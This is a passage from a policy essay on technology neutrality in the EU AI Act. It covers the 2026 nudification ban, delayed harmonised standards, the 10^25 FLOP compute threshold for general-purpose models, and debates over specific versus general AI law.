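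The old bans were neutral about technique, so more neutral wording would not have closed this gap. Their drafters assumed that AI of this kind harms people by influencing what they do. A nudification app does what its user wants and harms someone else, who may never have heard of the app. Reed found similar hidden assumptions in the EU's older directives.

The Commission cannot extend Article 5, so the ban needed an amending regulation. It became part of the simplification package that the Commission had proposed on 19 November 2025 in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council approved the text on 29 June. The Official Journal dates the regulation 8 July 2026, although *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, gives 29 May. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission's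 proposal.

That is quick for an EU law, but the ban was part of a package that legislators urgently wanted to finish, and it might well have taken longer on its own.

The new wording is itself a good example of neutral drafting because it names no type of model. A provider may not market an AI system whose purpose is to generate the prohibited material. The provider of a general image generator breaks the rule only if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Recital 12 of the European Union's regulation measures those safeguards against the state of the art, so providers will have to do more as filters improve, without any change to the text. Neutral drafting may make this ban last, but the ban could be written only after someone had noticed the harm.

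### Late standards, later duties

The requirements for high-risk systems depend on technical detail that the Act does not contain. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but legislators left the definition of "appropriate" largely to harmonised standards. A provider who follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply. This is Koops's multi-level legislation, except that private organisations write the lower-level rules.

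The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, and set a deadline of April 2025. According to the European Parliament's timeline, they missed both that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. One harmonised standard, on quality management for AI providers, came out in October 2026, while the others were still in development. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose AI models by then. It refers providers of these models to a code of practice, which does not give them the same presumption.

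The legislators responded by postponing the high-risk duties. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun. Its recitals attribute the delay to the standards and to the member states, which were late in setting up their supervisory authorities.

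The postponement will have effects long after 2027. Article 111 exempts a high-risk system from the duties if its type and model was already on the market when they began, unless its design changes significantly. A company that starts selling a recruitment program in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting those duties. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

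The Act's abstract drafting made the delay in standards more harmful, though it did not cause it. If legislators had put the technical detail in the Act, firms would have had something to follow in August 2026, but it would have dated from negotiations that ended in 2023. Article 41 allows the Commission to write "common specifications" when the standards bodies fail to deliver, but the European Union's regulation lists these among the delayed items too.

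### Who should fill in the details?

Almada argues that neutral law works by delegation, but delegation can hand political choices to unelected people. For example, the European Commission claims "a certain margin of discretion" in applying the criteria that would settle whether refusing someone a flat is as serious as refusing them a loan, which is hardly a technical question.

The objection is stronger against standards. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, and industry experts do much of their committees' work. A committee might have to decide, for example, how much more often a recruitment program may wrongly reject women than men before its provider must correct it. That is a decision about fairness, and the companies that sell such programs have an interest in it. Parliament can veto a delegated act, but if it objects to a harmonised standard, the Commission decides how to respond.

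Defenders of delegation reply that legislatures cannot revise technical rules often enough. The Omnibus partly supports this, since it took almost eight months and fills 41 pages of the Official Journal. Repeating that procedure for every new line in a documentation form would be impractical. The argument is weaker for choices about fairness, where the difficulty is disagreement rather than a lack of expertise.

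Delegation has not been fast so far either. Parliament and the Council agreed on a new ban within eight months of the Omnibus proposal, while the standards bodies produced one harmonised standard in more than three years. The comparison is rough, because a single ban is much easier to write than a set of technical standards, but speed was supposed to be the advantage of delegating. The Act reserves bans for legislators, which looks sound in this light, especially because the new ban restricts freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, as Recital 14 acknowledges.

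Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian law professor, argued long before the AI Act that neutral drafting cannot keep law up to date by itself. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she describes four problems that technological change creates for law. New conduct may call for a new rule, it may be unclear how an old rule applies, a rule may cover too much or too little, or a rule may no longer serve a purpose. Neutral wording helps most with rules that would otherwise be tied to an outdated technique. It could not supply a ban on nudification that nobody had thought of, and abstract terms can add to uncertainty, as the dispute over the word "infers" shows. Bennett Moses therefore thinks neutral wording matters less than having institutions that can adapt the law as problems appear.

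The AI Act has such institutions on paper, but they are not yet working well. Several national authorities were late, and the first yearly review left Annex III unchanged. The Omnibus gave new supervisory powers to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models. The Act requires the office to have "adequate resources", but makes this subject to the EU's ordinary budget procedure, so the number of staff looking for new gaps in the law will depend on budget negotiations.

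## Should AI, or large AI models, have rules of their own?

The AI Act departs most clearly from technology neutrality in its chapter on general-purpose AI models. Some duties there depend on how much computation a developer used to train a model, rather than on what the model does.

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no separate rules for large AI models. The Commission assumed that every AI system had an intended purpose and that companies would sell finished systems. OpenAI's ChatGPT fitted neither assumption well. People used it for essays, computer code and wedding speeches, and other companies could build products on the model behind it.

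Meyers and colleagues think lawmakers could have kept the original scheme by holding whoever sells a finished system responsible for it, no matter who built its model. But suppose a small firm builds a recruitment tool on a large company's model, and the tool ranks women below equally qualified men. The firm will blame the model, which it did not train and cannot inspect, and the model's developer will reply that it never offered the model for recruitment. Companies were already blaming each other in this way during the negotiations. Lawmakers also believed that some risks came from the models themselves, however they were used.

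### The chapter on general-purpose models

The chapter that Parliament and the Council added defines a general-purpose AI model mainly by its "significant generality". The provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law, with some exemptions for open-source models. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

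A model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the recitals describe as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to measure, the legislators added a presumption that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). For language models, engineers usually estimate the total as follows:

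training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) put the training data of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on that much data takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, which is just below the threshold, while training one with 120 billion takes about 1.1 × 10^25, which exceeds it.

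A provider whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission. The provider can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, but under the Act this should succeed only "exceptionally". The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission added a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as one indication that a model is general-purpose, and conceded that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

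### The objection of France, Germany and Italy

In November 2023, a few weeks before negotiators reached a deal, the French, German and Italian governments objected to two tiers of rules for models. They insisted that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", and they proposed codes of conduct for model developers instead. DOT Europe, a lobby group for internet companies, joined other industry bodies in making much the same argument. France and Germany also had a commercial interest in light rules, because each was home to a young developer (Mistral in France, Aleph Alpha in Germany) that hoped to compete with American companies.

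The objection is fair to the threshold, since a model does not change abruptly when its training passes 10^25 operations, but it is much weaker against the chapter as a whole. Suppose a model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. No provider would list that as an intended purpose, and Annex III does not mention it, so a law that covered only applications would not require the provider to test for it before release. Criminal law would punish whoever used the nerve agent, but probably only after people had been harmed.

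### Does training compute track risk?

The case for the compute threshold is mostly practical. Developers can estimate compute before training starts and outsiders can check the figure, whereas capabilities can't be tested until there is a model. Researchers had also found "scaling laws", which describe how language models improve predictably as developers add compute and data. More capable models can do more harm in the wrong hands, and more people come to rely on them. Caputo adds that large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, so a compute threshold puts the burden on a few rich companies and spares their users.

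Meyers and colleagues accept that firms wanted a specific number but doubt that this one will remain a good guide to risk. One reason is distillation, in which a developer uses a large "teacher" model to train a small "student". If training the teacher took 3 × 10^25 operations, training a student with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 7 × 10^23, roughly a fortieth as many, yet the student might inherit some of the teacher's dangerous abilities. Under the Commission's guidelines, the student counts as part of the original model if the teacher's developer made it, but not if another company did, so two identical students could be subject to different duties.

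Developers can also get good results from small models that specialise in one task, or from several such models working together. An agent's risk depends heavily on what the user lets it do. An assistant that can only draft emails is much less dangerous than the same assistant with the password to the company's bank account, although the training compute is identical.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supplied new evidence in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

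This supports the critics' general point, but it does not show that any of these models fell below the EU threshold, which is ten times lower. A model that took 4 × 10^25 operations would be consistent with Anthropic's statement but four times over the threshold. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, also points out that Anthropic's strongest models could have used more, since the statement says only "most".

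The statement is stronger evidence against the American threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but if it had stayed in force with that threshold, it would have missed most of the Claude models of 2026.

The AI Act provides for this kind of change. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as after algorithmic improvements (ai-act-law.eu). A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to an internal note summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have changed the figure by early December.

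Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its aim. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A dangerous ability that took 4 × 10^25 operations in 2024 would take 10^25 in 2026 and half that in 2027, so the Commission would have to lower the threshold to keep catching models with that ability. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and a model that led the field in 2024 is ordinary now. If the aim is to catch only the leading models, the threshold should probably rise, so a single number cannot serve both aims.

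Other measures have problems too. Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users, which does not depend on technique and is easier to count and harder to manipulate. It suits risks that grow with exposure, such as a popular chatbot giving bad medical advice, but not the nerve agent, because one user is enough to cause harm and a model has no users before release. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, but Kaplan notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

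Meyers and colleagues expect compute to matter less as the AI Office gains experience in judging models directly. Direct assessment seems feasible while only a few companies make the most capable models. However, LexisNexis lists the criteria for systemic risk among the work that the Commission gave lower priority in 2026, so the Office may depend on the compute threshold for longer than Meyers and colleagues expect.

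### Neutrality along the value chain

The Act also assumes a fairly simple chain of companies, in which one provides a model, another builds a system on it and a third uses the system. Meyers and colleagues argue that real arrangements are more complex and change quickly. They propose "value-chain neutrality", under which the law would not favour one way of dividing the work without good reason.

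They cite the telecoms rules of 2002 as a warning. The definition of a network lasted well, but the definition of a service depended on carrying signals. Internet calling services such as Skype therefore escaped some of the duties of telephone companies, even though customers used both to talk to each other. The companies argued about this until lawmakers removed the distinction in 2018.

The gaps in the AI Act appear after something has gone wrong. If a chatbot contributes to a user's death, the Act specifically requires the provider of the underlying model to report the incident only if the model is above the systemic-risk threshold. Even then, the provider must tell the authorities but has no specific duty to warn other companies that use the model. Meyers and colleagues want every company in the chain to share the information others need to deal with such incidents. They would still let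 the law make one company primarily responsible before a product goes on sale, so that several firms do not repeat the same checks.

This division is sensible, but a duty to share whatever others need is vague, and a small supplier may not know what to send. Value-chain neutrality therefore faces Koops's trade-off between durability and certainty. Fixed roles do not guarantee certainty either, since *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* finds the boundary between a model and a system unclear. It describes a Chinese case about AlienChat, an app that produced obscene material. The court held the app's developers responsible, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because the app's own components had elicited the material.

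Amazon and Microsoft supported the project behind the CERRE paper. Both host other companies' models on their cloud platforms, so they have a stake in how the law treats intermediaries. The three authors take sole responsibility for their views. A threshold based on user numbers would also be unlikely to favour the largest companies.

### The case for specific rules

Paul Ohm, an American law professor, argues in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010) that it can be good for a technology-specific law to go out of date, because legislators then have to decide again how much power the police should have. A technology-neutral law can extend old powers to new technology without another vote.

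The American law on "pen registers" shows both the appeal of this argument and its weakness. In 1986 Congress defined these as devices that record the numbers dialled on a telephone line, which left it unclear whether the law covered the internet. The question returned to Congress, which settled it in the Patriot Act of 2001, about six weeks after the September 11 attacks. Elected members voted on the change, but the conditions hardly favoured careful debate.

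The 10^25 threshold mostly lacks the benefit Ohm describes. When the figure goes out of date, the Commission revisits it, and Parliament does not have to reconsider whether compute is the right test.

In *Data Protection by Design and Technology Neutral Law* (2013), Mireille Hildebrandt and Laura Tielemans argue that a law sometimes needs technology-specific rules to have neutral effects, because a particular design can weaken a right without any change to the law's wording. A bank that refuses a loan using a written scorecard can explain the decision by pointing to the card. If the bank replaces the card with a neural network, the customer has the same legal right to an explanation, but that right becomes much harder to use. A special duty to document and test the network could restore the old level of protection.

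This is a good argument for specific rules where a technology has demonstrably weakened a protection. It supports duties about opacity much better than it supports a compute threshold, since a small neural network can be as hard to explain to a customer as a large one.

Ojanen's 2025 article examines this debate in nine policy documents on the AI Act, including the final text. Industry groups tended to use neutrality to defend innovation, while civil society groups cared more that the law would keep protecting rights. Ojanen concludes that departing from neutrality for general-purpose models made the Act more future-proof, because it brought in systems that the original scheme did not properly cover.

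That conclusion is convincing for the chapter but less so for the threshold. The chapter's basic definition depends on a model's generality, and legislators could have kept it without mentioning FLOP. Ojanen also measures future-proofing largely by how much the law covers. A law can cover a great deal and still classify it badly, and policy documents cannot show how well the threshold identifies dangerous models.

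### The case for general law

Opponents of AI-specific law think legislators should ban harms regardless of the tool used to cause them. *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), an essay from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, concludes that there should be no AI regulation at all. It argues that killing people is already illegal, "whether with a hammer, an automobile" or a machine that runs AI. The essay also quotes Colorado's definition of AI, which closely resembles the EU's, and challenges readers to show that it excludes an ordinary light switch.

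The light switch example is an exaggeration, but the dispute over whether logistic regression "infers" shows that the definition is a real problem. The essay is strongest on discrimination. A general ban would apply to a bank that rejected women unfairly, whether it used a neural network, a scorecard or a prejudiced manager. But a rejected customer would have to suspect discrimination and then prove it, and she might have no evidence without records of how the bank built and tested its software. The essay also predicts, without giving figures, that New York's proposed AI safety law would probably kill more people than it saved, by delaying life-extending inventions.

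In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) makes a fuller case for leaving new technology to the courts. When lifts were new, American judges applied the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. Legislatures then added detailed rules on ropes, brakes and operators, and Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Dickinson regards such laws as a warning against specific legislation. But early statutes also required safety clutches and automatic doors, which seem like good ideas, so the history is less one-sided than he suggests.

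His best modern example is defamation. ChatGPT once falsely stated that an Australian mayor had been in prison for bribery. Defamation law can apply to such statements because it has never required a human author. In 1983 a Georgia court held a telephone company liable for printing a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear" in its directory. Courts can likewise ask whether an AI company designed its model carelessly, or left a false statement in place after learning of it.

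Accidents are harder to handle. Dickinson concedes that when a self-driving car swerves to avoid something that isn't there, it may be impossible to trace the error to anyone's carelessness. He suggests several solutions from existing law, including strict liability, under which the victim need not prove fault. He also discusses law professor Mihailis Diamantis's proposal to call an AI reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average of all humans and AIs doing the same task.

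Suppose human drivers cause two injuries per million miles and self-driving cars cause one. While humans drive 90% of the miles, the average is 1.9, so a self-driving system that causes 1.5 is reasonable. When self-driving cars drive 90% of the miles, the average falls to 1.1, so the same system is negligent. The standard would become stricter as the technology improved, without a new statute.

This is an advantage over a fixed threshold, but it depends on cases reaching judgment. Dickinson cites *Huang v. Tesla*, which followed the death of a driver whose car steered into a highway barrier on Autopilot. Tesla settled in 2024, so the court never decided whether the design or the driver was to blame. Lawsuits are also poorly suited to catastrophes. If a model helped someone kill thousands of people, the damages could exceed everything its developer owned, so the developer would have too little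 financial reason to prevent harm beyond what it could pay for.

Dickinson also warns that large companies will capture specific rules and use them against smaller rivals. This is a serious worry about standards committees, but it applies less to the 10^25 threshold, which puts extra duties on companies that can afford huge training runs and exempts most of their smaller competitors.

### What the evidence on innovation covers

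*Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026), a second CERRE paper also supported by Amazon and Microsoft, examines whether regulation harms innovation. It finds that rules encourage innovation most when they set ambitious goals and leave firms free to choose how to meet them. Studies often show an inverted U-shaped relationship between strictness and innovation. Very weak rules cost firms money without changing what they do, stricter ones push them to invent, and extremely strict ones drive them out of the market. Meyers and de Streel reject deregulation as a general cure for Europe's economic problems.

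Much of this evidence comes from environmental law, where officials can measure carbon emissions and put a price on them. Nobody has a similar way to measure unfairness or loss of privacy, so the authors themselves expect the right level of strictness to be harder to find in digital markets.

Two of Meyers and de Streel's examples also favour specific rules. The EU's decision to mandate the GSM mobile standard helped Nokia and Ericsson become world leaders, while the United States let several standards compete. Carmakers cheated on emissions tests, and Meyers and de Streel suggest that phasing out combustion engines might have worked better than emissions limits because a ban is harder to cheat.

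Their findings are more about how a rule constrains firms than about what triggers it. The 10^25 threshold determines which providers have extra duties, as a weight limit determines which drivers need a lorry licence, but it does not specify how to build a model. The duties themselves are mostly flexible, since providers must assess and reduce risks but can largely choose their methods. Guidance could still make the duties more prescriptive in practice. Meyers and de Streel report that the Commission may examine developers more intrusively if they do not follow its voluntary code of practice, which gives firms a strong reason to treat the code's methods as compulsory.
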